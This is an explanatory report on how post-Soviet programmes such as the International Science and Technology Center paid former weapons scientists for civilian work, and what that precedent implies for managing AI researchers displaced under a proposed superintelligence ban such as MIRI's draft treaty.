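# Redirecting weapons scientists after the Soviet collapse as a model for managing AI researchers under a ban

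## The question, and what an AI ban would prohibit

When a state closes down a dangerous line of work, it can seal the laboratories and destroy the equipment, but the people who did the work still know how to do it. Seizing the files does not remove their tacit knowledge, the skill they learned from practice and colleagues that documents do not fully convey. One response is redirection, which means paying people with dangerous expertise to do permitted work. It differs from conversion, which turns a weapons institute or factory to civilian production.

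The best-known case of redirection followed the collapse of the Soviet Union in December 1991. The successor states could not pay for the weapons programmes they inherited, and the scientists and engineers in them lost much of their income. Western governments feared a proliferation brain drain, in which dangerous expertise would pass through emigration, visits or remote work to a programme they wanted to prevent. The term does not cover a physicist who left Moscow for an ordinary university post abroad. The governments responded by paying former weapons scientists to do civilian research. These were people who had worked on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or on the missiles to deliver them, and whose programme had shrunk or closed. Much of the money went through the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC), which the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia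 founded under a 1992 agreement.

Advocates of an AI ban now cite the ISTC as a precedent. An AI ban is a legal prohibition, national or by treaty, on developing AI beyond a stated level. It need not prohibit the use of existing systems. A ban would create displaced practitioners, people whose current AI work would become illegal, but most people with AI skills would not be among them. Some of the displaced would be core researchers, the few people able to advance the most capable systems, whom a government outside the ban would most want to hire. Whether a ban would need lists of such people, paid work for them or limits on where they may go depends on what it prohibits.

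### Limits on training

The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty of fifteen articles with commentary, published in November 2025. Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta, who wrote it, belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from AI. In its *Summary* of the draft, MIRI calls catastrophe the most likely outcome if anyone builds a superhuman AI with present methods.

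The draft aims to prevent artificial superintelligence (ASI), which Article II defines as AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No one can reliably predict before training what a new system will be able to do, so Scher and colleagues regulate the amount of computation used in training. Training uses arithmetic to adjust a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. A floating-point operation (FLOP) is a single calculation, such as multiplying two numbers with fractional parts. The total FLOP measures a training run's scale.

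Article IV prohibits any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer must give its code and data to an international technical body in advance, and inspectors from both the United States and China must approve the run on site and in writing. Smaller runs need no permission. A separate ceiling of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of models that predate the agreement.

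Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, perform roughly 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second if they run at half their top speed in a low-precision number format. At that rate they reach the lower threshold of 10²² FLOP in about a week and the upper threshold of 10²⁴ in two years. A hobbyist would not cross the lower threshold by accident. Leading developers had already passed the upper one by 2025. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 existing models above the upper threshold, all of which people could still use under the ban.

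The training limits affect companies and data centres. Large runs need thousands of specialised chips, and the draft requires states to gather every cluster larger than sixteen chips into monitored facilities. A researcher could follow all of these rules and still bring ASI closer by finding a method that gets the same result with fewer operations. The draft therefore also restricts research, and this is the restriction that would affect individuals.

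### Limits on research

Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". They argue for it anyway because the number of operations needed to train a model to a given level of ability has historically fallen about threefold each year. If that continued, an ability that takes 10²⁴ operations (FLOP) to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and developers could then reach it without telling anyone. A single invention can also outpace the trend. By one estimate they cite, the transformer, the network design behind current language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, or nearly two years' progress at once. Limits on computation alone would therefore not sustain a halt that may have to last decades.

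Article VIII therefore defines restricted research, the AI research that the ban covers. It has four parts:

- improvements to the training of general-purpose AI that would significantly raise its capabilities toward superintelligence, or dramatically reduce the computation it needs
- methods of spreading training over scattered machines so that ASI development could escape monitored facilities, and methods designed to evade the thresholds
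- advances in the manufacture of AI chips
- the design of faster or more efficient AI chips

An international Research Controls division would sort this research into controlled research, which could continue under monitoring, and prohibited research, which would have to stop. States could not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish prohibited research. A professor who stopped doing it but kept teaching it would be in breach.

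People could still legally run existing models, and the draft expressly encourages application-specific AI in fields such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery, materials science, climate modelling and robotics. The technical body could also exempt activities it deemed safe, such as self-driving vehicles, from the training limits.

The text nevertheless leaves unclear how many people would have to change jobs. The article restricts improvements that are "significant" or "dramatic", whereas the commentary describes a prohibition on all research that might make AI more efficient to train or more capable. An engineer who makes a training procedure a few per cent more efficient could probably continue under the article but would have to stop under the commentary. The head of the technical body could also change the restrictions immediately where delay would pose a security risk, so a project that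 was lawful when it began could be restricted a month later. Such a change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it.

### Checking on researchers

Article IX deals with compliance. Each state would give a domestic agency three duties: to stay in contact with researchers who work close to the restricted areas, to impose penalties that deter, and to provide a secure channel for people who stumble on a restricted discovery. On top of this, the Research Controls division would develop international checks, for which the article offers three examples:

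- interviews with people who used to do restricted research or who now work in adjacent areas, which the United States and China would conduct and the researcher's home state could oversee
- monitoring of the employment status of the same people
- auditors from the United States and China inside selected high-risk organisations, including former AI laboratories

The interviews and employment monitoring cover anyone who "previously worked" on restricted topics, so they would apply to people whose work was lawful at the time and who may have left the field the day the ban took effect. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because they estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute.

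The commentary on this article cites the ISTC as a precedent for two things. The first is employment monitoring, since the center kept Soviet nuclear researchers in peaceful jobs and in touch with foreign colleagues. The second is offering incentives, alongside penalties, to experts "who may find themselves unemployed as a result of this agreement". The commentary on Article VIII similarly cites Project Overcast, the secret American programme that hired German rocket engineers after the Second World War, as evidence that a state can control researchers by paying them well.

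Scher and colleagues do not report how many scientists the ISTC paid, for how long, or whether any of them would otherwise have sold what they knew. Their draft offers the ISTC as a historical example but sets out no employment programme of its own. No article obliges a state to retrain, hire or pay displaced practitioners, and there is no budget line for doing so. The draft promises personal help only to whistleblowers, who would receive protection from retaliation and, if they needed it, asylum.

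An earlier version of the text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. It has the same training thresholds and much of the same wording, and it also refers to the ISTC. The two versions differ in who is in charge, how broad the research restrictions are and how closely officials would track researchers.

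| | If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | An agency under a 15-member council, mostly by majority vote | The United States and China, by consensus |
| Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Silence from the agency for 30 days counts as approval, unless it extends the period | Inspectors from both countries must approve in writing |
| Better training methods | Restricted if they improve capability or efficiency at all | Restricted if the gain is significant or dramatic |
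| Kinds of AI other than machine learning | All research restricted | Restricted if it would materially advance toward ASI or undermine verification |
| Monitoring of individuals | Employment status and whereabouts | Employment status |

The later draft is stricter about training runs and more lenient toward people. The most important change for people is the removal of the word "whereabouts". An employer or a tax office can report whether someone has a job, but to know where a person is, a state has to require them to report travel or else watch them. The earlier draft would have allowed this for people not suspected of any offence. The removal protects liberty, but only to a limited extent, because the list of checks in Article IX is open-ended and the Research Controls division could put location monitoring back.

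### Proposals up to the end of 2026

By December 2026 no country had enacted an AI ban. Scher and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that the political will for their proposed agreement did not exist, and Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) repeated this when they republished the agreement in July.

National bills have begun to appear. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled one in the United States on 23 September 2026. Their official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposes a permanent ban on superintelligence, a pause in advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place, and prison terms of up to 20 years, which Sanders and Casar compare with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The pause would apply to systems trained using more than 10²⁵ operations, according to Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI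 Superintelligence Ban*. That is ten times the ceiling in the MIRI draft. The summary has no provision for the people whose work would end. Some of them may favour the bill, since current employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have endorsed it, according to Scripps News's *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. The bill has not left committee, and Sanders intends to revive it when the new Congress meets in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

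In Britain, Alex Sobel MP introduced a bill on 8 September 2026 that would ban superintelligence domestically and commit the government to seeking an international ban. This description comes from *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* by Miotti, a supporter of the bill whose organisation, ControlAI, campaigns for such laws.

The city council of Bloomington, Indiana, went further than any country has when it passed a ban on superintelligence in November 2026 (Indiana Public Media, *Mocked city council 'superintelligence' ban aims to spur action elsewhere*, 2026). Councilmember Dave Rollo, who wrote the ban, says the city cannot enforce it at present because experts disagree about where the threshold lies. He hopes other cities will copy it and force higher levels of government to address the subject.

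The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a milder plan in July 2026. Its scenario, *AI 2040*, is presented as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios, in *First look*, described the mechanism as a "verified slowdown", with several companies in several countries scaling up slowly and openly; Semafor called it a temporary pause of frontier research. If the companies stayed in business throughout, most of their researchers would probably keep lawful work in the field, and far fewer would be displaced than under the MIRI draft.

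### Four instruments

Proposals for dealing with the people themselves draw on four instruments, which differ in whom they burden and when.

Penalties punish people for doing forbidden work or passing on forbidden knowledge. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, for example, set fines and imprisonment for unauthorised disclosure. Penalties apply only to people whose offences are detected.

A registry is an official list of named people who have duties because they are on it, such as reporting a change of job. The employment monitoring in Article IX would in practice be a registry, since no agency can follow former researchers' careers without knowing who they are. The draft requires states to keep a register of chip clusters, with locations and serial numbers, and to update it every 90 days, but it has no equivalent rules on who would go on a list of people, who could read it or how a name would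 be removed.

A movement control is a legal limit on a person's travel, emigration or work for foreigners because of what the person knows. The American rule on "deemed exports" is a mild existing form. It requires an organisation to get a licence before sharing controlled technology with a foreign national, even inside the United States. Scher and colleagues list this rule among the powers a government could use to contain restricted research. Stricter forms would prevent the researcher from leaving the country.

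Redirection, with the ISTC as its main example, costs the sponsoring state money and leaves the scientist free to refuse. Governments in the 1990s could also keep expertise out of the wrong hands more directly, by inviting scientists to immigrate. The US Soviet Scientists Immigration Act of 1992 offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union and the Baltic states with expertise in weapons or other high technology. Scher and colleagues also cite that law, but as a precedent for granting asylum to whistleblowers.

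## How the post-Soviet science centers worked

### Weapons institutes without money

By the mid-1990s many research institutes in the former Soviet Union had between a quarter and a half of their 1980 budgets, and staff often waited months for their salaries. This account comes from the National Research Council's *An Assessment of the International Science and Technology Center* (1996), by an American committee that visited the institutes. Managers at Arzamas-16, the closed city (now called Sarov) where Soviet physicists had designed nuclear weapons, told the committee that the state gave them about a quarter of what it had before 1991. At the Ioffe Institute, a physics institute in St Petersburg, salaries rose from 25% of spending in 1991 to 65% in 1995, while research and equipment fell from at least 40% to 7% or less.

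The usual estimate of a mid-level researcher's pay was $100 a month, but it dates from the mid-1990s and is only a rough guide to 1992 because inflation was so severe. New contracts and grants rarely raised this pay, because institutes used them to cover wages they already owed. A sponsor who wanted money to reach particular researchers therefore had to pay them directly.

Some of the first Western money was general science aid. The International Science Foundation, set up in 1992, made more than 25,000 emergency grants of $500 to scientists and then supported some 3,500 research teams until 1995. This support was meant to keep basic research alive, and recipients did not need to know anything about weapons. Redirection programs used many of the same methods, such as small grants and foreign collaborators, but selected scientists for their knowledge of weapons. They did not require institutes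 to convert to civilian work, so a weapons institute whose staff took ISTC grants could remain a weapons institute.

### Two years from proposal to opening

Germany first proposed an international fund for Soviet weapons scientists in 1991. The United States, Germany and Russia proposed the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in February 1992. The European Community then took over Germany's part, and Japan joined. Negotiators initialled the agreement in Lisbon on 24 May, according to an *ISTC Fact Sheet* from the period, and the four parties signed it in Moscow on 27 November 1992.

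Translating the agreement into every official language of the Community delayed it in mid-1992, according to Alessi and Lehman's *Science in the Pursuit of Peace* (1998). Both men served on the center's governing board, so they know its procedures well but are hardly neutral about its merits. By the time the translations were ready, President Boris Yeltsin and the Russian parliament were in open conflict, and the center took another fifteen months after the signing to open. Members of parliament objected that diplomatic immunity would let the center's staff spy without punishment, and that foreign auditors would gain access to sensitive sites. Yeltsin dissolved the parliament in September 1993. In December the four parties signed a protocol that put the agreement into force provisionally, and the center opened on 2 March 1994, more than two years after the Soviet collapse.

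In the meantime, scientists from American weapons laboratories had begun exchange visits with their Russian counterparts, later known as the lab-to-lab programme, but they could offer little money. Staff already posted to Moscow prepared proposals while they waited, so the board could approve projects for thousands of scientists at its first meeting.

The founding agreement's main objective was to give weapons scientists "opportunities to redirect their talents to peaceful activities". It also aimed to help the move to a market economy, support basic and applied research, solve technical problems in fields such as nuclear safety, and bring the scientists into the international scientific community. The founders saw this work as temporary because they expected a market economy to reduce the danger, and Washington planned to end its contribution by 2003.

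The United States, the European Union and Japan paid for projects from the start, and Norway, South Korea and Canada joined them later. The projects went to Russia, Armenia, Belarus, Georgia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan. The governing board decided by consensus, so Russia could block a project, but each funder chose which projects its own money supported. Russia also supplied the center's offices and support staff, which Alessi and Lehman think made it a partner rather than just a recipient.

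### One project from proposal to audit

A typical Russian project began when a lead institute, such as the nuclear weapons institute in Sarov, and several partner institutes wrote a proposal that named the participating scientists and described their specialties and experience. The center saw the proposal only after a Russian government agency had approved it, so the government could exclude any person or subject it considered too sensitive.

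The center's staff then checked the technical quality of the proposal and the involvement of weapons scientists, and sent it to the governments on the board. In Washington the State Department arranged several reviews:

- Scientific advisers from the Energy Department's laboratories judged the quality of the research and worked out what percentage of the team were weapons scientists.
- The Defense, Energy and State departments and the arms control agency judged whether the project fitted American non-proliferation policy.
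- Other reviewers looked for dual-use problems, meaning civilian research that could also help a weapons programme.

Officials then ranked the proposals, because there were more good ones than they could fund, and told the American board member how to vote. The board usually met three times a year.

Once the board approved a project, the center and the institute signed an agreement that set the technical and financial goals and gave the center the right to monitor the site and audit the accounts. By 1998 the average project cost about $320,000 and lasted 30 months. The center paid the scientists' salaries directly into their personal bank accounts. Neither Russia nor the other host states taxed the payments, and an institute could take no more than 10% for overhead. The Russian side was supposed to cover health benefits, housing and building upkeep.

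The ISTC kept checking projects after work began. In 1999 its staff and representatives of the parties made more than 200 technical visits, and auditors examined the finances of more than 150 projects, according to the center's *Annual Report 1999*.

Project teams could include people who had never been weapons scientists. The United States would fully fund a project only if most of its scientists had worked on weapons of mass destruction. If it shared the cost with other parties, it would accept a smaller but still "significant" percentage. Alessi and Lehman defend this flexibility, arguing that weapons scientists needed colleagues who knew the civilian field they were entering. Among the experts on ISTC projects in 1995, 63% had a background in nuclear weapons, 16% in missiles, 4% in biological weapons, 3% in chemical weapons and 14% in other areas.

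The projects varied in how far they moved scientists from their old work. Alexander Potanin, a physicist in Sarov who had worked on nuclear weapons, used a 1995 grant to develop a high-temperature battery. General Atomics, an American company, later agreed to distribute it for use in deep oil wells. Virologists at Vector, a Siberian institute that works with Ebola and Marburg viruses, developed a hepatitis A vaccine and became its only Russian producer. A Sarov project that the United States was funding in 2005 built a test stand for studying implosions. The center classed all of these as peaceful research, but the test stand kept its team closer to the physics of weapons than the battery did.

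### What a participant earned

The ISTC's annual reports list the number of people it paid, the total it paid them and usually the days they worked. Dividing the pay and the days by the number of people gives a rough idea of the typical grant.

| Year | People paid | Total grants | Average days worked | Average pay per day | Average pay per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 17,815 | $22.6 million | 63 | $20 | $1,270 |
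| 2003 | 27,684 | $46.9 million | 72 | $24 | $1,700 |
| 2004 | 27,104 | $47.3 million | 74 | $24 | $1,750 |
| 2005 | 24,984 | $43.9 million | 73 | $24 | $1,760 |
| 2007 | 19,916 | $39.6 million | not reported | not reported | $1,990 |

The average participant in ISTC projects in 1999 earned about $105 a month from them, averaged over the whole year. A mid-1990s estimate put mid-level salaries at $100 a month, so the grant would have roughly doubled a scientist's income, and it was paid more reliably than the salary. Someone who worked on ISTC projects full time at the 1999 rate would have earned about $4,400 that year.

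Few participants worked full time on ISTC projects. The ISTC's *Annual Report 2003* equates that year's work with 9,062 full-time person-years, which implies a working year of 220 days. The center paid 27,684 people in 2003, so the average participant spent about a third of the working year on its projects. Of those people, 8,119 worked fewer than 25 days, nearly half worked fewer than 50, and only 1,564, or about 6%, worked 200 days or more. For most participants the money supplemented an institute job, and the center had no control over what they did for the rest of the year.

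### How many people, and whose money

The programme grew quickly. By March 1996 it had funded 236 projects involving more than 12,000 scientists. By the end of 1999 it had funded 842 projects worth $230 million, with more than 30,000 participants, and the ISTC's *Annual Report 2004* reported more than 60,000 researchers. By the end of 2007 it had funded 2,600 projects worth $786 million and involved 980 institutions, according to the ISTC's *Annual Report 2007*. Growth was slowing by then. The National Research Council's *The Unique U.S.-Russian Relationship in Biological Science and Biotechnology* (2013) gives a later count of about 2,760 projects, 74,000 participants and more than $860 million.

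These totals include many people who never worked on weapons. For example, the often repeated figure of 58,000 people in 765 institutes appears in the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *International Science and Technology Center (ISTC)* as a count of "weapons scientists and their team members", and it is misleading without the last four words. The ISTC's own reports count people in the same way. The 2004 report's total for the year includes anyone paid "for at least one day of activity". The 58,000 figure fits the center's cumulative total shortly before it passed 60,000 in 2004. It includes everyone who received some money, which is far more people than the former weapons scientists whom the center kept in civilian work.

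The ISTC's *Fact Sheets* report that by the end of 2017 the center had paid $569.4 million in research grants to more than 76,000 people, an average of about $7,500 each over more than two decades. They list the total value of funded proposals as more than $1.2 billion, so less than half of the money went to individuals as grants.

Western governments supplied most of the early money. The table gives their contributions in millions of dollars. The first column covers everything up to mid-1996, and each of the others covers new project funding in a single year.

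| Source | To mid-1996 | 1999 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 64.0 | 13.2 | 24.8 |
| European Union | 53.5 | 15.3 | 17.4 |
| Japan | 17.0 | 3.4 | 0.5 |
| Partners | none | 8.0 | 30.8 |
| Others | 5.3 | 2.8 | 0.8 |

From 1997 on, outside organisations known as partners used the center to commission research from former Soviet institutes. They paid the scientists through the center and benefited from its tax exemptions and auditors. Partners included the oil company Mobil and CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, which bought components for its Large Hadron Collider. By 2003 partners were the largest source of new project money, but this is weak evidence that the scientists had found commercial customers, because most of the money came from governments. In 2007 American government bodies supplied $18.4 million of the $21.8 million from partners, and non-government organisations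 of all countries supplied only $2.3 million.

The center's staff did try to make the work commercial. They paid for patents, trained project managers in business planning, and ran a programme to help teams find investors. The ISTC's 2005 annual report describes one result, a machine from Sarov and its business partners that would decorate fingernails and print small identification codes on them for use in hospitals and amusement parks.

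For the United States, the ISTC was a small part of an effort to secure Soviet weapons, materials and expertise. Congress began that effort in November 1991 with the Nunn-Lugar programme, named after Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. The annual budget grew from $400 million to about $1.1 billion by 2006, according to *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance* (Woolf 2006). The Nunn-Lugar programme provided the first $49 million of the American contribution to the ISTC, and the State Department then took over the funding.

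### The sister programmes

Ukraine had its own center in Kyiv, the Science and Technology Center in Ukraine (STCU), which followed the same model. The United States set aside $10 million for it in the 1992 budget, but the center started slowly. In 1996 the National Research Council was still urging Washington to appoint the center's American staff.

The US Energy Department ran two programmes without the multinational board. The first began in 1994 as the Industrial Partnering Program and later became the Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention. It paid weapons scientists to work on projects with commercial potential, whereas the ISTC also funded basic research that no company would buy. The second, the Nuclear Cities Initiative, began in 1998 and tried to bring civilian businesses and jobs to Russia's closed nuclear cities as the weapons complex shrank. It was closer to conversion than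 to redirection because it aimed to change a city's economy as well as the work of particular scientists.

The United States later applied the idea in Iraq and Libya. After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the State Department set up a center in Baghdad that paid stipends to former weapons scientists. After Libya renounced its weapons programmes in December 2003, the United States and Britain offered Libyan scientists civilian projects. Both schemes were much smaller than the ISTC. They also began after the two countries' weapons programmes had ended, whereas Russia kept its nuclear arsenal and the institutes that maintained it.

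### Russia leaves

In August 2010 President Dmitry Medvedev ordered Russia's withdrawal from the ISTC. The center still had 582 projects worth $246 million under way that year, and it kept its Moscow office open for almost five more years. In July 2015 it moved to Astana, Kazakhstan, and Kazakhstan took a permanent seat on the board alongside the United States, the European Union and Japan. The remaining members signed a new agreement in December 2015, and all had ratified it by December 2017.

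The new agreement keeps alternative employment for weapons scientists as one of the center's aims but extends its mission to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers anywhere in the world. Any country may now apply to join. Much of the current work has little to do with former Soviet weapons scientists. The ISTC's *Fact Sheet* describes one project that prepares medical services in Southeast Asia for chemical or radiological emergencies and another that improves the security of hazardous sites in eastern Europe and Central Asia.

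Since the invasion of Ukraine, the Russian government has accused both the ISTC and the STCU of helping to develop biological weapons. The ISTC denies this and points out that Russian officials approved the same biological projects while Russia was a member, including 206 biotechnology projects in Russia worth $86 million. It also states that Russia benefited from about $1.5 billion in funding. That figure must include more than ISTC projects, because the center's total for all countries was only a little over $1.2 billion at the end of 2017. The US Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Russian Federation FactSheet* (2022) gives the same $1.5 billion as the amount ISTC member states spent on reducing weapons threats in Russia, which may cover more than the center's own projects.

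The STCU still has its headquarters in Kyiv. Like the ISTC, it now works on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear security more broadly, and it funds research in several former Soviet states besides Ukraine.

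## Whether the science centers prevented a brain drain

The governments that paid for the ISTC wanted to keep dangerous expertise out of weapons programmes such as those of Iran, Iraq and North Korea. The center achieved this if its grants stopped some scientists who would otherwise have helped such a programme. Counts of projects and people paid do not show whether this happened.

Sponsors could not directly observe whether the science centers prevented a brain drain, because scientists who sell weapons knowledge hide the sale, and so do the buyers. Even a complete list of sales would not show how many more would have taken place without the grants. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for the US Congress, testified to the Senate that the United States had only a limited ability to demonstrate that its aid had worked, because Russia restricted access to sites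 and because the effect of aid on a scientist's motives is inherently hard to assess.

Some observers have judged the programmes by the small number of known transfers. Bellona (2008), an environmental organisation that follows Russia's nuclear industry, thought that an American redirection programme had "apparently worked" by that measure. But there might have been few transfers even without the programme. Schweitzer (2000), in *Swords into Market Shares*, noted that few Russian weapons scientists had sold secrets so far, while tens of thousands had left their laboratories to work as traders and handymen. Most people who left weapons work in those years apparently found other ways to earn a living without help from a science center.

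The case for the centers depends on the claims that scientists were tempted to sell what they knew, that grants reduced the temptation, and that hostile weapons programmes received less help as a result. Surveys provide evidence on the temptation and its link with grants, but evidence on the help that weapons programmes received is limited to scattered cases.

### What the scientists told their visitors

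A National Research Council committee assessed the ISTC in 1996, two years after the center opened. Committee members visited 13 institutes and met about 100 scientists. The committee concluded that the center had met its primary objective of giving weapons scientists other work, and that the work was of high quality. The scientists said they valued the contact with foreign colleagues, and one praised the center for not being corrupt. The committee thought the grants made the scientists less likely to emigrate, "except, perhaps, to Europe or the United States".

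The committee's findings were the impressions of well-informed visitors. It mostly met people the center was paying, and it had no comparison group of scientists without grants. The objective it judged, providing opportunities for peaceful work, was also easy to meet, since a center could do that even if nobody who took the work would have sold a secret.

The National Research Council committee was more cautious about what the center could prevent. It warned that one or two people like Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who gave the Soviet Union secrets of the American atomic bomb, could cause harm even without large-scale emigration. It concluded that the ISTC could not by itself stop determined espionage but could realistically reduce the incentives to sell knowledge. This affects how to interpret all the later studies, because a programme can make the average scientist much less interested in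 selling knowledge and still fail because of a single exception.

### The 2002–2003 survey

Deborah Yarsike Ball, an analyst at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, and Theodore Gerber, a sociologist, collected the only systematic evidence on whether Russian scientists were tempted to work in "rogue" states, by which they meant North Korea, Iran, Syria and Iraq. They surveyed the scientists before or around the time of the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. In *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005), they reported that a fifth of those surveyed would consider working in one of these countries.

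Ball and Gerber questioned 602 physicists, biologists and chemists at 20 institutes. Half had received Western grants, 12% had applied unsuccessfully, and 38% had never applied. *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue*, a summary of a lecture Ball gave in 2004, reports that 12% of the scientists with Western grants said they would be willing to work in one of the four countries, compared with 25% of those without. With about 300 people in each group, a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, although the sample came from only 20 institutes. If the grants caused the whole gap, they would have changed the answer of about one recipient in eight.

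The gap probably overstates the effect. Western sponsors chose whom to fund, and scientists chose whether to apply. A physicist with good English and Western contacts was more likely to win a Western grant, and was probably also less interested in moving to North Korea. The best comparison in the survey would be between people who won grants and people who applied but failed, because both groups wanted Western money. But the second group contained only about 72 people, and the 25% figure combines them with people who had never applied. The survey also counted Western grants of all kinds, not only those from redirection programmes.

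One result suggests that income was not the only thing that mattered. The conference paper *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue* reports that grants from Russian sources did not reduce scientists' willingness to work in the four countries. If money alone made the difference, Russian grants should have helped as well. Contact with foreign colleagues may have given scientists something to lose. Alternatively, the Russian grants may have been too small to matter, or the scientists who won Western grants may already have looked to the West.

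The survey is also relevant to whom a programme should pay. Scientists who had done weapons-related research were no more or less willing than others to work in the four countries. Older scientists, women and people who lived in or near Moscow were less willing. A later analysis of the same survey, *Scientists in a Changed Institutional Environment*, found that younger scientists were more likely to hold individualistic norms than norms of duty to society. The ISTC's American funders gave priority to senior weapons scientists, who were not the people most inclined to leave. That priority still makes sense if the aim is to limit damage, because those scientists knew the most.

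The survey has two more limitations. The Ministry of Atomic Energy, which ran Russia's nuclear weapons laboratories, refused Ball and Gerber access to its institutes, so the sample left out the scientists whose departure the West had feared most. The State Department's science center programme funded the survey to find out whether its own grants worked. The numbers may still be right, but respondents who depended on Western grants had a reason to give answers a Western questioner would like.

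Being willing to consider a job is also far from taking it, and nobody followed the 602 scientists to see where they went. A fifth said they would consider such a move, but most of the 602 favoured controls on the right of weapons researchers to work abroad, so the group did not regard it as an ordinary career choice.

### What small grants did for basic scientists

The strongest evidence that grants changed behaviour comes from the International Science Foundation's $500 emergency grants, which were funded by the financier George Soros and unrelated to weapons. The economist Ina Ganguli could estimate their effect because the foundation had to hand out the money quickly and used a simple rule. Scientists qualified if they had published at least three articles in recognised journals between 1988 and 1993.

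Ganguli (2011), in *Saving Soviet Science*, illustrates her method with two imaginary Moscow physicists of similar age and specialty. Each published two articles in 1992. One had also published an article in 1988 and so qualified for a grant, while the other's earlier article came out in 1987, too early to qualify. People on either side of such a cutoff should be very similar in other ways, so a difference that appears between them after 1993 is probably due to the grant. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. It addresses a weakness in the Ball and Gerber comparison, where grant winners may already have differed from other scientists.

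Not everyone who qualified applied, so being just above the cutoff raised a scientist's chance of having a grant by only about 15 percentage points. Ganguli therefore divided the differences between scientists just above and just below the cutoff by 0.15. From 1994 to 1997, those just above it published about 0.4 more articles, which implies about 2.6 extra articles for each scientist who got a grant because of the rule. Her regressions, which make the same adjustment more carefully, give 1.9 extra articles, from a base of 1.7 for scientists just below the cutoff. The share still publishing between 1998 and 2002 rose by 40 percentage points from a base of 50%. *Saving Soviet Science*, the published version (Ganguli 2017), again finds that the grants more than doubled publications among scientists near the cutoff and kept people in science.

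That is a very large effect for a single payment, even one worth about a year's salary in 1993. Dividing by 0.15 multiplies any error in the original difference by more than six. Ganguli also compared eligible and ineligible scientists, whether or not they took the money, and found that eligibility raised publications by about 20% a year. She treats this as a lower bound, but even that would make the grants very good value.

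Ganguli found that the grant had no significant effect on emigration overall, but that it reduced emigration by 32 percentage points among Moscow scientists who stayed in research. A separate $1,000 grant for the best scientists' research teams seems to have made it easier for the team leaders to leave, probably because it kept them productive until they found a post abroad.

Her data cannot show whether anyone joined a weapons programme. She counted people as emigrants if they published from a foreign address, and as having left science if they stopped publishing. A physicist who went to work in secret for Iran would normally have stopped publishing, and so would have been counted as having left science. The scientists she studied were also basic researchers, mostly at the Academy of Sciences, rather than bomb designers.

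Staying in science is a mixed result if the aim is to stop proliferation. It was a success for Soros, who wanted to save Soviet science. For the founders of the ISTC, a weapons designer who became a trader had also stopped designing weapons, at no cost to the sponsor. A grant that kept the designer in a laboratory preserved skills that a hostile government might want to buy. The grant was worthwhile if the designer would otherwise have taken an offer from Iran, but perhaps not if the alternative was a job in a bank.

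### How many scientists the money reached

Even if grants reduce temptation, they can do so only for people who receive them. GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001), an audit of State Department funding for the centers in Moscow and Kyiv, found that about 6,500 senior weapons scientists worked on US-funded projects in 2000. Officials at the centers estimated that between 30,000 and 75,000 such scientists worked in Soviet institutes when the country collapsed. The range is so wide that the programme's reach could have been modest or considerable.

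| Senior weapons scientists paid | Number | Share of 75,000 | Share of 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| By US-funded projects in 2000 | about 6,500 | 9% | 22% |
| By US-funded projects, 1994–2000 | about 9,700 | 13% | 32% |
| By all sponsors since 1994 | about 21,000 | 28% | 70% |

The State Department told GAO that anecdotal evidence suggested the sponsors had reached about half of the senior scientists, but it could not prove this. It relied on the scientists' governments to certify that the people it paid had weapons experience, and had no independent way to check. Some of the most worrying scientists worked at four biological institutes under the Russian Ministry of Defence. These institutes had never sent the center a proposal, so no foreign government could offer their staff anything.

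The grants paid for an even smaller share of working time. Of the senior scientists on US-funded projects in 2000, 48% spent 50 days or fewer on them and another 27% spent 51 to 100 days. Only 207 people, about 3%, spent at least 200 days. Assuming that people in each group averaged about the midpoint of its range, the total was roughly 2,000 full-time years. That is 3% to 7% of what 30,000 to 75,000 people could have worked in a year, although the real share was higher because many had retired, died or changed careers by then.

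The auditors' main criticism concerned the time scientists spent outside the centers' projects. The centers checked the projects fairly closely. Their staff visited each one at least once and interviewed scientists in confidence, and the Pentagon's audit agency examined 84 projects in 1999 and 2000. These checks uncovered mostly small offences. In the most serious case at the Kyiv center, a man charged for hours when he was in hospital, and he paid the money back. Technical auditors often found that scientists had worked more hours than they claimed.

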